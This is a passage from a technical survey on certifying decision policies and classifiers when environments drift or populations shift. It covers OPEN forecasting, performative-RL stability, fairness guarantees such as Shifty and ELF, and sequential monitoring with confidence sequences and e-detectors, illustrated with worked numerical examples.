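In the factory log, running will earn a new robot 9.5 tomorrow if it runs today and 10 if it walks. The plain average is 0.1 × 9.5 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.95, which reflects the wear that the behaviour policy causes. Giving today's runs a weight of 10 and today's walks a weight of zero changes this to 0.1 × 10 × 9.5 = 9.5, which is what always running would lead to. In general,

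E_π[J_{i+1}(π) | J_i(π)] = E[ρ_i Ĵ_{i+1}(π) | M_i],

where ρ_i is the importance weight for episode i and Ĵ_{i+1}(π) is the weighted performance estimate for the next one. Two consecutive runs get a combined weight of 100, which is large but much better than 10²⁰. The assumption makes this saving possible, because OPEN can learn the change over a single day and then apply it repeatedly.

The next step is a regression that predicts each performance from the one before, but OPEN has only noisy estimates of both. Noise in the value being predicted averages out, but noise in the predictor biases the fitted slope towards zero, and more data doesn't remove this bias.

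Suppose many new robots run every day, so that all the weights equal 1, and each return is the robot's performance that day plus independent noise with a standard deviation of 5. Performance is 10 on the first day and 9.5 on the second, so the slope should be 0.95. Least squares, with a line through zero, divides the average product of the two days' returns by the average square of the first day's. This gives 95/(100 + 25) = 0.76. Applying that slope five times predicts a performance of 2.5 on day 6, when the true value is 7.7. (Chandak and colleagues derive a general formula for this bias by treating the errors in the two values as uncorrelated. That is right here, but with logs from another policy both errors depend on ρ_i, so the bias can be a different size.)

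OPEN removes the bias with an instrumental variable, which is a quantity that correlates with the predictor but not with the predictor's noise. The simplest choice is the performance estimate from one episode earlier. OPEN first predicts each estimate from the earlier one, which filters out the noise, and then predicts the next performance from the filtered value. When both relationships are straight lines through zero, the two steps combine into

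slope = Σ Ĵ_{i−1} ρ_i Ĵ_{i+1} / Σ Ĵ_{i−1} Ĵ_i.

The robots' performance on the third day is 9.025. The average product of first-day and third-day returns is therefore 90.25, and the average product of first-day and second-day returns is 95. Their ratio is 0.95, the correct value. The noise no longer matters because the formula never multiplies a return by itself.

The version used in the experiments reduces variance by applying the importance weights to the squared errors instead of to the values being predicted. If the candidate policy itself generated the log, every weight is 1 and OPEN works without distinguishing active from passive drift, since the logged policy caused the same changes that the candidate would.

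### Tests of OPEN, and the missing margin of error

Chandak and colleagues tested OPEN on four simulated problems.

| Problem | What changes | Kind of drift |
|---|---|---|
| Toy robot | Running lowers all later returns | Active |
| Mountain car, a standard control problem | The car's acceleration weakens in proportion to how fast it has been driven | Active |
| Insulin dosing | The patient's body moves back and forth between two configurations | Passive |
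| Dispatching four air ambulances across 34 conflict zones | The rate of urgent calls rises and falls, and ambulances slow down with use | Hybrid |

Each log had 2,000 episodes, and the task was to predict a policy's performance over the next 200. For the toy robot, the behaviour policy mostly walked and the evaluated policy mostly ran. In the other problems, the behaviour policy was an even mixture of the evaluated policy and random actions. To find the correct value, Chandak and colleagues copied the simulated environment at the end of the log and averaged the evaluated policy's performance over 30 possible futures.

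The experiments compared OPEN with a version of Prognosticator, which assumes passive drift, a weighted average over the whole log, which ignores drift, and an average over only the last 400 episodes. The average over the whole log worked well in stationary environments, but its bias grew as the drift got faster. Prognosticator followed the changes better, and OPEN generally did better still. In the one toy robot run shown in detail, OPEN correctly forecast that performance would fall faster after deployment than it had in the log.

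OPEN also beat Prognosticator on insulin dosing, where the drift was passive and the second weight unnecessary. Chandak and colleagues attribute this to Prognosticator's Fourier basis, which extrapolates poorly. So part of OPEN's advantage on the other problems may come from a better forecasting method rather than from its treatment of active drift. At high drift speeds, OPEN's estimates were sometimes noisy enough to raise its mean squared error.

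The main theorems prove that OPEN is consistent for linear relationships with one past value, meaning that the estimated slope converges to the true one as the log grows without limit. The experiments used 400 past values (the appendix gives 300 in one place). They also used different instruments, because a single importance-weighted estimate was too noisy to be a good instrument. The proof divides by the average product of successive performances, which goes to zero if the motors wear out completely, so it can't cover a log that continues until the robot stops working.

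OPEN doesn't calculate a confidence interval, and no theorem gives one. If the instrument correlates only weakly with the predictor, the formula divides by a number near zero and the estimate can vary widely. Chandak and colleagues say that using OPEN as it stands in safety-critical settings would be irresponsible. They describe a "tough choice" between methods that provide intervals but assume stationarity and a method that allows for active drift but provides no interval. OPEN's forecast isn't enough to certify a candidate, but it could still be a good reason to reject one that passes an ordinary test.

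### When retraining settles down

Another line of research studies what happens when people keep retraining a system on data it has influenced. *Performative Prediction* (2020) introduced the idea for predictions that change the people they are about. *Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2022) extended it to MDPs whose transition probabilities and rewards depend on the deployed policy. For example, pedestrians may behave differently around self-driving cars, and lending decisions can change the finances of the groups they affect.

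Let V(π′, π) be the expected return from running π′ in the environment that deploying π produces. A policy π is performatively stable if no alternative π′ has V(π′, π) > V(π, π). It is performatively optimal if no alternative π′ has V(π′, π′) > V(π, π). Only the second definition accounts for how deploying π′ would change the environment.

Mandal and colleagues show the difference with two actions, a and b. If the policy chooses a with probability θ, then a earns 0.5 − εθ and b earns 0.5 + εθ. Always choosing b is stable because both actions then earn 0.5, so switching gains nothing. But with ε = 0.2 and θ = 0.25, a earns 0.45, b earns 0.55, and the policy averages 0.525. Retraining on these data would drop a because it earns less, and b's reward would then fall to 0.5.

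The gap can be much larger than that. Suppose the toy robot's wear levels off, so that running on a share p of days eventually multiplies all returns by 1 − p/2. Running still beats walking at every level of wear, so the only stable policy is to run every day. That policy earns 5 a day, while always walking earns 8. A robot that runs on a share p of days earns (8 + 2p)(1 − p/2) = 8 − 2p − p², which is lowest at p = 1, so the stable policy is the worst one available. Retraining reaches it in a single step.

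*Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) proves a similar result for prediction: stable points can have the highest possible loss, even when retraining provably converges. A later overview, *Performative Prediction* (2023), compares stable points to echo chambers, because the data collected there never contradict the model. The worn-out robot's log has the same problem, since it correctly records running at 5 and walking at 4.

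Retraining doesn't always converge. If the environment reacts strongly enough, each new policy can make the next one obsolete. Mandal and colleagues prove convergence under two conditions, both stated in terms of a policy's occupancy measure d, which is the expected discounted number of times it takes each action in each state. First, changes in the rewards and transition probabilities can be at most ε_r and ε_p times the change in d. Second, the objective has to include a penalty of (λ/2)‖d‖², which favours spreading activity over many states and actions, with

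λ > 12 S^(3/2) (2ε_r + 5Sε_p) / (1 − γ)⁴,

where S is the number of states. With 10 states, γ = 0.9 and both sensitivities at 0.001, λ would have to exceed about 197,000. If each reward is between 0 and 1, the total discounted reward is at most 10, so a penalty of that size would leave the policy with almost no reason to pursue reward.

The condition is sufficient but far from necessary. Mandal and colleagues ran experiments on a grid where one agent steered but simulated followers could override it. Retraining converged with λ = 1 when the followers responded smoothly to changes in the agent's policy. It failed to converge when they responded abruptly or when λ was too small.

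### Later work on stability

*Performative Reinforcement Learning with Linear Markov Decision Process* (Mandal and Radanović, 2024) extends the convergence result to a standard model of environments with very many states. *Performative Reinforcement Learning in Gradually Shifting Environments* (2024) studies a setting closer to the toy robot's, in which each environment depends on the previous one as well as on the deployed policy. But its analysis requires the dependence on the previous environment to be below 1, so that the effects of old conditions fade. The toy robot doesn't meet this requirement, because walking prevents further wear but doesn't repair existing damage.

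Chen and Huang (2025), in *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning*, aim for an optimal policy rather than a stable one. They point out that stability is neither necessary nor sufficient for optimality, and give what they describe as the first polynomial-time algorithm that converges to an optimal policy. It requires an environment that responds smoothly to policy changes, a minimum frequency of visits to every state, and a penalty that outweighs the environment's response. The algorithm chooses each update by comparing the performance of slightly altered policies. Measuring that performance in a real system would require deploying those policies, and each trial on a robot could add wear.

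When the environment reacts abruptly, a stable policy may not exist. For prediction, *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) solves this by drawing a model at random from a mixture. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) adds that such a mixture can be converted into a single stable model under the stricter conditions of the early work.

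In *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning*, Mandal (2026) finds that mixtures are less effective when policies also change the transition probabilities. With no assumptions about the environment's response, an algorithm can reach local stability, which weights each improvement by how often the deployed policies visit the state concerned. A better route through states they rarely reach therefore counts for little. Global stability compares the mixture with the full value of every alternative policy. Mandal proves that an algorithm learning from the deployed policies' trajectories can't, in general, reduce the remaining gap to global stability below the order of γε_P/(1 − γ), where ε_P limits how far a change of policy can move the transition probabilities. Even global stability evaluates each alternative in the environments that the mixture produced, so for the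 worn-out robot, the evaluation would ignore the motor wear that walking avoids.

None of these definitions of stability limits harm. An insulin policy could be stable and still cause dangerously low blood sugar every week if every alternative received less reward in the environment the policy had produced. Retraining also involves deploying a series of intermediate policies before reaching a stable one, and the convergence theorems don't require any of them to be safe.

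A certificate is valid only while the environment stays as it was when the data were collected, which doesn't require the policy to be stable. In the model of Mandal and colleagues, once the environment has responded to a policy, it stays the same for as long as that policy is in place. Always walking is unstable, but the walking robot's environment never changes, so a certificate for 8 a day would remain valid until somebody retrained the robot. To certify a new policy in the same way, somebody would have to run it, wait for the environment to respond, and only then collect the data for the safety test. But this would mean deploying the policy before it had a certificate, which is the risk that evaluating it from another policy's logs was supposed to avoid.

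## Fairness guarantees when the population changes

A policy's certificate can become invalid even if the policy does not affect its environment, because the population it is applied to may change. Fairness requirements are especially vulnerable to such changes. Most research on this problem concerns classifiers, which assign one label to each person instead of making a sequence of decisions.

Suppose a classifier flags benefit claims as fraudulent, and its fairness requirement allows it to wrongly flag at most 20% of honest women. It wrongly flags 10% of honest women in group A and 30% in group B. If 70% of honest women belong to A and 30% to B, the overall rate is 0.7 × 10% + 0.3 × 30% = 16%, and the classifier meets the requirement. If the shares later become 40% and 60%, the rate rises to 22% and the classifier no longer meets it, even though the classifier and its error rate within each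 group haven't changed. The overall rate exceeds 20% whenever B makes up more than half of honest women.

Capping the rate separately for A and B would avoid this, since the rate within a group doesn't depend on the group's size. This classifier would fail the cap for group B from the start. Separate caps also need enough data on every group, and they protect only against changes in the groups listed in advance.

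### Reweighting old data to the new proportions

*Fairness Guarantees under Demographic Shift* (Giguere, Metevier and colleagues, 2022) presents Shifty, a family of algorithms that keep the single overall requirement but certify it for the new population. The algorithms need that population's demographic proportions but no data from it. They follow the Seldonian procedure with a modified safety test.

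Let T be the group whose share may change, X a person's features, Y the true label and S the attribute that the requirement protects. In the example, S is sex and T is A or B. Primes mark the same quantities after deployment. Demographic shift then means that

Pr(T′ = t) ≠ Pr(T = t) for at least one group t, and

Pr(X′, Y′, S′ | T′ = t) = Pr(X, Y, S | T = t) for every group t.

The groups can grow or shrink, but the mix of people inside each group has to stay the same. Old records from group B are then as informative as new ones, but the old data contain too few of them. Shifty corrects for this by weighting each record by its group's new share of the people the requirement covers, divided by the group's old share. Here A's weight is 0.4/0.7 = 0.571 and B's is 0.6/0.3 = 2. The weighted average error in the old data is 0.7 × 0.571 × 10% + 0.3 × 2 × 30% = 22%, which is the error rate in the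 new population.

A user is more likely to know the new shares among all claimants than among honest women. Let q_t be group t's new share of the whole population, and let ξ stand for being one of the people the requirement covers. The weight is

φ(t) = Pr(ξ | t) q_t / [Pr(t | ξ) × Σ_u Pr(ξ | u) q_u],

where the sum runs over all groups u. Suppose honest women make up 20% of the claimants in A and 40% of those in B. Then B makes up 60% of honest women when it reaches only 43% of all claimants, and the classifier breaks the requirement once B exceeds a third of them. (The proof treats the old probabilities in this formula as known exactly, although in practice one estimates them from the data. A group that is missing from the old data has no weight at all, because the formula would divide by zero.)

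For the safety test, Shifty calculates the weighted errors in the held-back data and an upper confidence bound on their average. If the user knows only an interval for each group's new share, Shifty searches the possible combinations of shares for the highest bound and uses that bound. Unlike testing many candidates, trying many combinations on the same data doesn't increase the failure probability, because only the bound for the true shares has to hold and the highest bound is at least as high.

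Wider intervals require more data. The table shows how many honest women the test data must include for this classifier to pass at δ = 0.05, using a normal approximation and assuming the observed rates match the true ones.

| Largest share of B among honest women | False-positive rate at that share | Honest women needed |
|---|---|---|
| 30% (no shift) | 16% | about 230 |
| 40% | 18% | about 1,200 |
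| 45% | 19% | about 5,700 |
| More than 50% | More than 20% | No number is enough |

Giguere and colleagues implement the test with Student's t-test, which is exact only for normally distributed data. Weighted errors aren't normally distributed, since each one is either zero or the group's weight. The approximation improves as the sample grows, and they recommend other confidence intervals when data are scarce. Hoeffding's inequality is one alternative, but it would require about 6,700 honest women instead of 1,200 to allow for a 40% share.

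### Experiments with Shifty, and a replication

The experiments in *Fairness Guarantees under Demographic Shift* used two data sets. The first, Adult Census, describes 48,842 people from the 1994 US census, and the experiments used only those recorded as black or white. The classifiers predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, and the fairness requirements compared predictions for the two races. The simulated shift reduced one sex's share of the population from 32.4% to 15%. The second data set covers 43,303 students at a Brazilian university. The classifiers used entrance exam scores to predict whether a student's grade average would exceed 3.0, and the fairness requirements concerned sex. The simulated shift increased one racial group's share of the population from 0.6% to 30%.

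Giguere and colleagues ran 25 trials for each amount of training data, with δ = 0.05. They compared Shifty with Seldonian and quasi-Seldonian algorithms that do not account for the shift, and with three other fairness methods (Fairlearn, Fairness Constraints and RFLearn). Two of the requirements were demographic parity, which allowed the groups' rates of positive predictions to differ by at most 0.05, and disparate impact, which required the lower rate to be at least 80% of the higher one.

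Shifty returned unfair models in fewer than 5% of trials in every experiment. The Seldonian algorithms returned models that were fair on the training population but often unfair after the shift. On the census data, the other three methods violated the disparate impact requirement in every trial, even without a shift, though two of them weren't designed for that requirement. Violations can be small even when the failure rate is 100%. RFLearn also violated the demographic parity requirement in every trial, but its average gap was 0.0675, only 0.0175 above the limit of 0.05.

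Twenty-five trials are few for checking a 5% failure rate, because even if none of them produces an unfair model, the true rate could be as high as 11%. The result is more convincing because it held for two data sets, five definitions of fairness and many training-set sizes. However, Giguere and colleagues created the new populations by resampling the old data, so the mix of people inside each group stayed the same. This was a sensible way to test the algorithm, but it provides no evidence that real populations change this way.

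"No Solution Found" counts as fair, so it matters how often Shifty returned no model. On the census data with known shares, Shifty needed slightly more training data than the Seldonian algorithms to return a model consistently. On the Brazilian data, it usually returned no model for three stricter requirements, which compared error rates between the sexes. Every comparison method exceeded the 5% limit on those three requirements. The size of the shift may partly explain these results. A group that grows from 0.6% to 30% of the population gets a weight of about 50, and a test set of 30,000 records would include only about 180 of its members to represent 30% of the future population.

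In a second set of experiments, Shifty received only intervals for the new shares. For the census data, the share of the smaller sex could be anywhere from 16.2% to 66.1%. The 15% share from the earlier experiment lies just outside this interval, so a certificate based on the interval wouldn't have covered it. Giguere and colleagues judged each model on the worst population within the intervals. Shifty again stayed within its 5% limit, but it more often returned no model. With enough data, the models it returned were generally about as accurate as those from the other methods.

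Buchner, Schutte and colleagues (2023), in *[RE] Fairness Guarantees under Demographic Shift*, reran the experiments with slightly adjusted original code and approximately reproduced the results, using 80 hours of computing. They couldn't compare exact numbers because the original paper shows its results only as plots, so they released their raw results. They also question the accuracy comparison, because Shifty and the other methods used different types of classifier and different optimisers. Shifty can in theory train any type of model, but its code uses only CMA-ES, a gradient-free optimiser that needs more time and data. The replication therefore supports the fairness results more strongly than the claim that fairness doesn't reduce accuracy.

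### Limits on how much fairness can deteriorate

Reweighting by group isn't enough if the people within a group also change. In *Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift*, Chen, Raab and colleagues (2022) calculate how much a given classifier's fairness violation can grow under a shift of limited size. One of their fairness measures is the gap between two groups' rates of positive predictions.

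In covariate shift, the mix of features within each group changes, but people with the same features keep the same odds of each label. Let β_g be the share of group g that receives a positive prediction, and let ω_g(x) be the factor by which features x become more or less common in that group. Chen and colleagues prove that

new gap ≤ old gap + Σ_g √(β_g (1 − β_g) × Var(ω_g)).

The change in a group's rate is the covariance between the classifier's decisions and ω_g, which can't exceed the product of their standard deviations. If both groups have β = 0.5 and Var(ω) = 0.04, each group's rate can change by at most 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, so a gap of 0.05 could grow to 0.25. With β = 0.9, each rate can change by at most 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06.

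Applied to the honest women, the same argument gives a loose bound because it uses only the size of the shift. The weights 0.571 and 2 have a standard deviation of 0.65, and the errors have a standard deviation of 0.37. The false-positive rate could therefore rise by up to their product, 0.24, from 16% to 40%. Shifty calculates the correct figure of 22% because it also takes into account which group grew and how often the classifier errs in that group.

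In label shift, the share of people with a positive label changes within each group, while people with the same label keep the same mix of features. If this share changes by at most B_g in group g, the gap between two groups grows by at most

Σ_g B_g × |true-positive rate − false-positive rate|.

If the true-positive and false-positive rates are 0.8 and 0.2 in both groups and each group's share of positive labels changes by at most 0.05, the gap between the groups' rates of positive decisions can grow by up to 0.06. It can grow more with a more accurate classifier, whose decisions depend more on the label. The bound doesn't account for the direction of the changes, so it is too high when both groups' shares move the same way. Label shift doesn't affect a limit on the gap between groups' false-positive rates, because those rates are calculated only from people with negative labels.

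Chen and colleagues tested the bounds on about 1.6 million US survey records covering all fifty states from 2014 to 2018. They used classifiers that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 and measured the gap between women and men. They applied the covariate-shift bound to differences between states, because those were mostly in people's features, and the label-shift bound to changes within a state over time, because those were mostly in the labels.

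For the changes over time, the bound overestimated the growth of the gap but had the right order of magnitude. For the differences between states, the bound on the gap was useful only for some of the classifiers' decision thresholds. These results are respectable, since the real data met neither assumption exactly. But Chen and colleagues could measure the shift because they had data from both years, whereas someone certifying a classifier in 2014 would have had to guess it. The bounds also treat the current gap as known, so a certificate would need a further margin for sampling error. If features and labels shift together, combining the two bounds requires knowing the populations in between.

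### Certifying each subpopulation

Kang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Some Distributional Fairness with Subpopulation Decomposition*, bound a classifier's average loss instead of a gap between groups. The bound covers every population that is within a chosen distance ρ of the old one and gives every group the same share of each label. They reason that training data are often biased, and that a classifier that has merely learned the bias will do badly on such a population. They use the Hellinger distance, which is 0 for identical populations and 1 for populations that have nothing in common.

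The method divides people into subpopulations by group and label. If only the sizes of these subpopulations can change, the loss inside each stays fixed, so the method only has to search over sizes to find the worst case. Suppose there are four subpopulations of 25% each, and the classifier errs on 10% of people in three of them and 30% in the fourth, for an overall error rate of 15%. With ρ = 0.1, the fourth subpopulation can grow to 36%, so the certificate guarantees an error rate of at most 17.2%. If people's features can also change inside each subpopulation, the bound must also cover the worst such change.

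Kang and colleagues compared their bounds with the losses on 30,000 randomly generated populations for each of six data sets. The bounds were tight when only the sizes changed and looser when the features changed too. They also give a version that allows for sampling error. They show that if the error rate is at most ε in every subpopulation, the groups' rates of positive predictions differ by at most ε, but only in a population where the groups have equal shares of each label. The certificate doesn't cover a future population without that property, and if no population within ρ has it, the method can't issue a certificate.

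The methods differ mainly in what the user has to know about the future.

| Method | What can change | What the user supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Shifty, known shares | Group shares | The new share of every group |
| Shifty, unknown shares | Group shares | An interval for every group's share |
| Bound for covariate shift | Features within groups, but not the odds of a label given the features | A limit on the variance of ω_g in every group |
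| Bound for label shift | Label shares within groups, but not the features given the label | A limit on the change in every group's share of positive labels |
| Subpopulation certificate, sizes only | Sizes of the subpopulations | A Hellinger distance ρ |
| Subpopulation certificate, general | Sizes of the subpopulations and features within them | A Hellinger distance ρ |

Intervals for group shares are the easiest of these to defend, because enrolment records and population forecasts give shares directly but don't give Hellinger distances. However, the methods that require group shares make the strongest assumption about what stays fixed. An article from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute describes a fairness correction that worked in development but made fairness slightly worse in a new environment, and concludes that models can be both robust and fair only under strong assumptions about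 the shift.

### Judging decisions by their later effects

A classifier can satisfy all these requirements and still leave people worse off. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (Weber, Metevier and colleagues, 2022) uses the example of a bank whose loan decisions affect applicants' savings two years later. Its algorithm, ELF (Enforcing Long-term Fairness), learns from a log of each applicant's features, the existing classifier's prediction and the later outcome, and doesn't need a model of how loans affect savings.

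A group's average outcome must be at least τ, which is usually the average under the existing classifier. ELF estimates the new classifier's average outcome by importance weighting and then applies a Seldonian safety test.

ELF assumes that the outcome for a given person and prediction doesn't depend on which classifier made the prediction. This assumption would fail if, for example, approving far more loans pushed up house prices for everyone.

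Weber and colleagues tested ELF on records of young people in US foster care, using classifiers that predicted whether someone would have a full-time job after leaving care. They required that average outcomes not fall for white or for Black youth, with δ = 0.1 for each. In an experiment where predictions strongly affected outcomes, ELF didn't return an unfair classifier in any of 500 trials. All the other methods violated the requirement for Black youth every time, and for white youth often or always. ELF returned no classifier with fewer than 1,000 records, but returned one 91% of the time with 4,096. Its accuracy with 1,000 records was 83%, compared with over 90% for the other methods, and the difference shrank as the data grew.

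Weber and colleagues simulated the later outcomes in this experiment with a formula that added random noise to a fixed multiple of the prediction. More positive predictions therefore meant better outcomes on average, and the requirement amounted to giving each race at least as many positive predictions as the existing classifier did. The other methods had no access to this information, so their failure isn't surprising. The experiment confirms that ELF's statistics work, but a realistic test would need decisions that help some people and hurt others.

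Weber and colleagues warn that the guarantee holds only if the world stays the same between data collection and deployment, and that this assumption is harder to believe when outcomes are long-term. If outcomes take two years to measure, the newest usable decisions are two years old on the day of deployment. If the average outcome, on a scale from 0 to 1, can drift by 0.0001 a day, the certificate needs a deduction of 0.073 for those two years alone. Weber and colleagues leave guarantees under drift to future work.

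### From classifiers to policies

ELF's problem is a contextual bandit with one decision per person, where the prediction is the action and the later outcome is the reward. Metevier and colleagues published a Seldonian algorithm with fairness guarantees for contextual bandits in 2019, and both Shifty and ELF build on it. Their technique lets a user write a fairness requirement as a formula containing several rates. It calculates a confidence interval for each rate, with failure probabilities that add up to δ, and combines the intervals into a bound on the whole formula. Giguere and colleagues use it for requirements such as disparate impact. They note that the bound is valid but can be looser than necessary because it ignores how the rates depend on one another.

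Weber and colleagues also describe several approaches to longer sequences of decisions. Wen and colleagues (2021) use an MDP with separate rewards for the decision-maker and the people affected, and enforce requirements such as demographic parity throughout the sequence. Ge and colleagues (2021) and Hu and Zhang (2022) enforce fairness in non-stationary settings, such as a recommender system whose users' interests change. Both methods need an accurate model of the environment in advance, so they can't certify a policy from a log alone.

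Recent work on high-confidence fairness still often assumes a fixed population. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference*, certify a representation, which is a processed version of the data that other people can use to build classifiers. With probability at least 1 − δ, no classifier built on the representation will have a demographic parity gap above a chosen limit, even if someone designs it to be unfair. That is an ambitious guarantee, but it assumes that all records come independently from the same distribution. (It also assumes that the test uses the most unfair classifier possible, which Luo and colleagues approximate by training one.)

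A team can build a fairness certificate for a policy by combining methods already described. If the mix of patients changes but each group responds to treatment as before, the team can apply Shifty's group weights to each patient's return or harm. If the logs come from another policy, the team multiplies each patient's importance weight by the group weight. If an importance weight can reach 27 after three steps, a group weight of 2 raises the maximum to 54.

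If the groups' performance drifts smoothly, the team can forecast each group separately, as SPIN does for each policy, and put a limit on the gap between them. This takes more data when a group is small. Suppose a group accounts for 100 of 1,000 episodes, returns have a standard deviation of 0.2, and the data came from the policy being evaluated. With straight-line forecasts for the day of deployment, the 95% margin on the gap between this group and everyone else is about 0.08. The team therefore couldn't certify a gap of at most 0.05 even if the forecast gap were zero. It would need about 2,700 episodes in total, and more if the forecast gap were above zero.

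The policy may also influence who arrives. Chen and colleagues mention that people may stop applying for loans in response to a lender's decisions, so the intervals given to Shifty would have to cover changes that the policy itself causes. Such changes can even make a certificate look safer, when the classifier drives away the people it treats worst. If women in group B get tired of false accusations and stop claiming benefits until they make up only 10% of honest women, the false-positive rate falls to 12%, well within the 20% limit.

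## Monitoring a certificate after deployment and withdrawing it

Every certificate described so far depends on an assumption about the future, such as a limit on drift or a range for each group's share. After deployment, the team can check whether the policy still meets its requirement. This is easier than certifying the policy was, because the policy now generates its own data, so every importance weight equals 1. But the team will want to check repeatedly, and an ordinary test controls its error rate for only one check.

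### Why a weekly test raises false alarms

Suppose a certificate allows harm in 5% of episodes. Each week the team tests that week's data, and each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm. Even if the policy stays safe, the chance of at least one false alarm in 52 independent tests is 93%. If the team instead retests all the data so far, the tests overlap, so the chance of a false alarm grows more slowly, but it still grows. *When Your Model Stops Working* (Farran, 2026) calls this a fundamental trap, because anyone who repeats a fixed-sample test on an endless stream of data will eventually get a false alarm.

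Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, simulated the problem with a sequence of zeros and ones whose true mean was 0.6. They computed a standard lower bound on the mean with a permitted error of 10%. The bound was wrong in no more than 10% of runs when they computed it once, at a sample size chosen in advance. But when they recomputed it as data arrived, the share of runs with at least one wrong bound quickly passed 10%.

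If the review dates are few and fixed, the team can divide δ equally among them. With δ = 0.05, twelve monthly reviews get about 0.004 each. *Deciding When to Decide* (2026) uses this correction in a monitor that checks, at fixed times, whether a deployed decision is still good enough. With no final review date, the shares must keep shrinking. Giving half of δ to the first review, a quarter to the second and so on leaves the twentieth with about 0.00000005. Podkopaev and Ramdas found that the bounds under this schedule fail to tighten as data accumulate. A schedule whose shares shrink more slowly did better, but still gave looser bounds than a method designed for continuous use.

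### Confidence sequences and bets

Such a method produces a confidence sequence, which is a series of confidence intervals. A 95% confidence sequence has a 95% chance that *every* interval contains the true value, however many there are, whereas ordinary 95% intervals only have that chance individually. The team can therefore check the results after each episode and stop whenever it likes.

One way to build a confidence sequence is to treat testing as gambling. A gambler starts with 1 unit of money and, before each episode, bets all of it that the policy will cause harm. The money doubles if the policy causes harm and otherwise shrinks to about 0.947 of its previous value. At a harm rate of 5%, the game is fair, because 0.05 × 2 + 0.95 × 0.947 ≈ 1. At any lower rate, the gambler loses money on average.

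In a fair game, no stopping plan can raise the gambler's expected money above the 1 unit they started with. If the gambler had more than a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20 units, planning to stop at 20 would break this limit. So if the certificate is true, the money reaches 20 with a probability of at most 5%, over any number of episodes (Ville's inequality). The money therefore measures the evidence against the certificate, and the team raises an alarm when it reaches 20, or 1/δ. The team can also run a similar test for every possible harm rate. The rates that no test has yet rejected give a confidence sequence for the true rate.

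If the harm rate jumps to 10% at the start, the evidence grows on average by a factor of e^0.0207 per episode, since 0.1 × ln 2 + 0.9 × ln 0.947 = 0.0207. The alarm requires the evidence to reach 20, and ln 20 = 3.00, so it comes after about 3.00 / 0.0207 = 145 episodes, including about 14 harms. This delay varies by chance, with a standard deviation of roughly 130 episodes. At a harm rate of 20%, the alarm would come after about 31 episodes and six harms.

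The best bet depends on the new harm rate. Doubling the evidence after a harm is best if the rate rises to 10%, but too aggressive if it rises only to 7%. In that case the evidence shrinks on average, and the alarm will probably never sound. Multiplying by 1.4 after a harm and by 0.979 after an episode without one would detect the rise to 7% in about 800 episodes. Since nobody knows the new rate in advance, practical methods adjust the bet to recent data or spread the money over several bets.

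A test that can be stopped at any time is slightly less sensitive. In one simulation, *Anytime-Valid Confirmation of Label-Shift Corrections* (2026) compares a betting-based test of this kind with an ordinary test whose sample size was fixed in advance. With 50 observations, the ordinary test detected the difference in 99.3% of trials and the betting-based test in 96.3%.

### A good record delays the alarm

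The figure of 145 episodes assumes that the certificate was false from the start. Under drift, a policy is more likely to be safe for a long time and then become unsafe. Suppose it runs for 1,000 episodes at the permitted harm rate of 5% before the rate rises to 10%. During those 1,000 episodes, the evidence falls on average by a factor of e^0.0167 per episode, from 1 to about 0.00000006. After the rate rises, the evidence takes about 800 episodes to return to 1, and the alarm comes after about 950 episodes and 95 harms instead of 145 and 14. If the first 1,000 episodes had caused no harm, the return to 1 would take about 2,600 episodes.

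Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, avoid this delay by starting a new test at every episode, so that a good record no longer counts against an alarm. One version tracks whichever test has the most evidence, which is equivalent to raising the evidence to 1 whenever it falls below 1. Another adds up the evidence from all the tests, and detects a change at least as quickly for the same threshold.

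In exchange, the guarantee is weaker. With a new gambler starting at every episode, one of them will eventually get lucky, so a false alarm is certain if monitoring goes on for long enough. Shin and colleagues prove only that the average time to a false alarm is at least 1/δ, which is 20 episodes for a threshold of 20. That bound covers the worst case. At a harm rate of 5%, the topped-up version of this test averages about 1,300 episodes before a false alarm, but a team that wants a guaranteed average of 1,000 has to raise the threshold to 1,000.

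Shin and colleagues also describe a compromise in which later tests start with less money, so that the starting amounts add up to at most 1. This restores the 5% limit on ever raising a false alarm, but the detection delay grows with the logarithm of the time before the change. The table compares the options when the harm rate rises from 5% to 10%, using average growth rates. In the last row, the test that begins at episode j starts with 1/(j(j + 1)).

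| Test | Guarantee if the certificate stays true | Delay if the change comes after 1,000 episodes | Delay after 100,000 episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never restarts, threshold 20 | At most a 5% chance of ever raising an alarm | 950 | 81,000 |
| Topped up to 1, threshold 20 | At least 20 episodes to a false alarm on average | 145 | 145 |
| Topped up to 1, threshold 1,000 | At least 1,000 episodes to a false alarm on average | 330 | 330 |
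| New tests start with less money, threshold 20 | At most a 5% chance of ever raising an alarm | 810 | 1,260 |

A test that never restarts is nearly useless for a policy meant to run for years. A team that can investigate alarms easily should probably accept occasional false ones, but if each alarm means taking patients off a treatment that works, the option in the last row of the table looks better.

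### Tracking the risk of a deployed system

Podkopaev and Ramdas designed their monitor for classifiers, but it can also monitor a policy if each episode is treated as a prediction and harm as the error. The monitor first computes an upper bound on the original error rate from data held back before deployment. After deployment, it maintains a confidence sequence for the current error rate. It raises an alarm when the lower bound from that sequence exceeds the original upper bound by more than a tolerance, such as five percentage points. Each bound has at most a δ/2 chance of failing, so the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most δ.

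The test allows some tolerance because many changes in the data are harmless, and a test for any change would keep interrupting a system that still works. In one experiment, Podkopaev and Ramdas trained a small neural network on clean images of handwritten digits, then gave it distorted ones, with a tolerance of 10 percentage points. Only shifting the digits within the image consistently raised the alarm, although this is perhaps the mildest of the distortions to a human eye. In another experiment, they added three levels of fog to photographs, and only the thickest consistently caused enough errors to raise the alarm.

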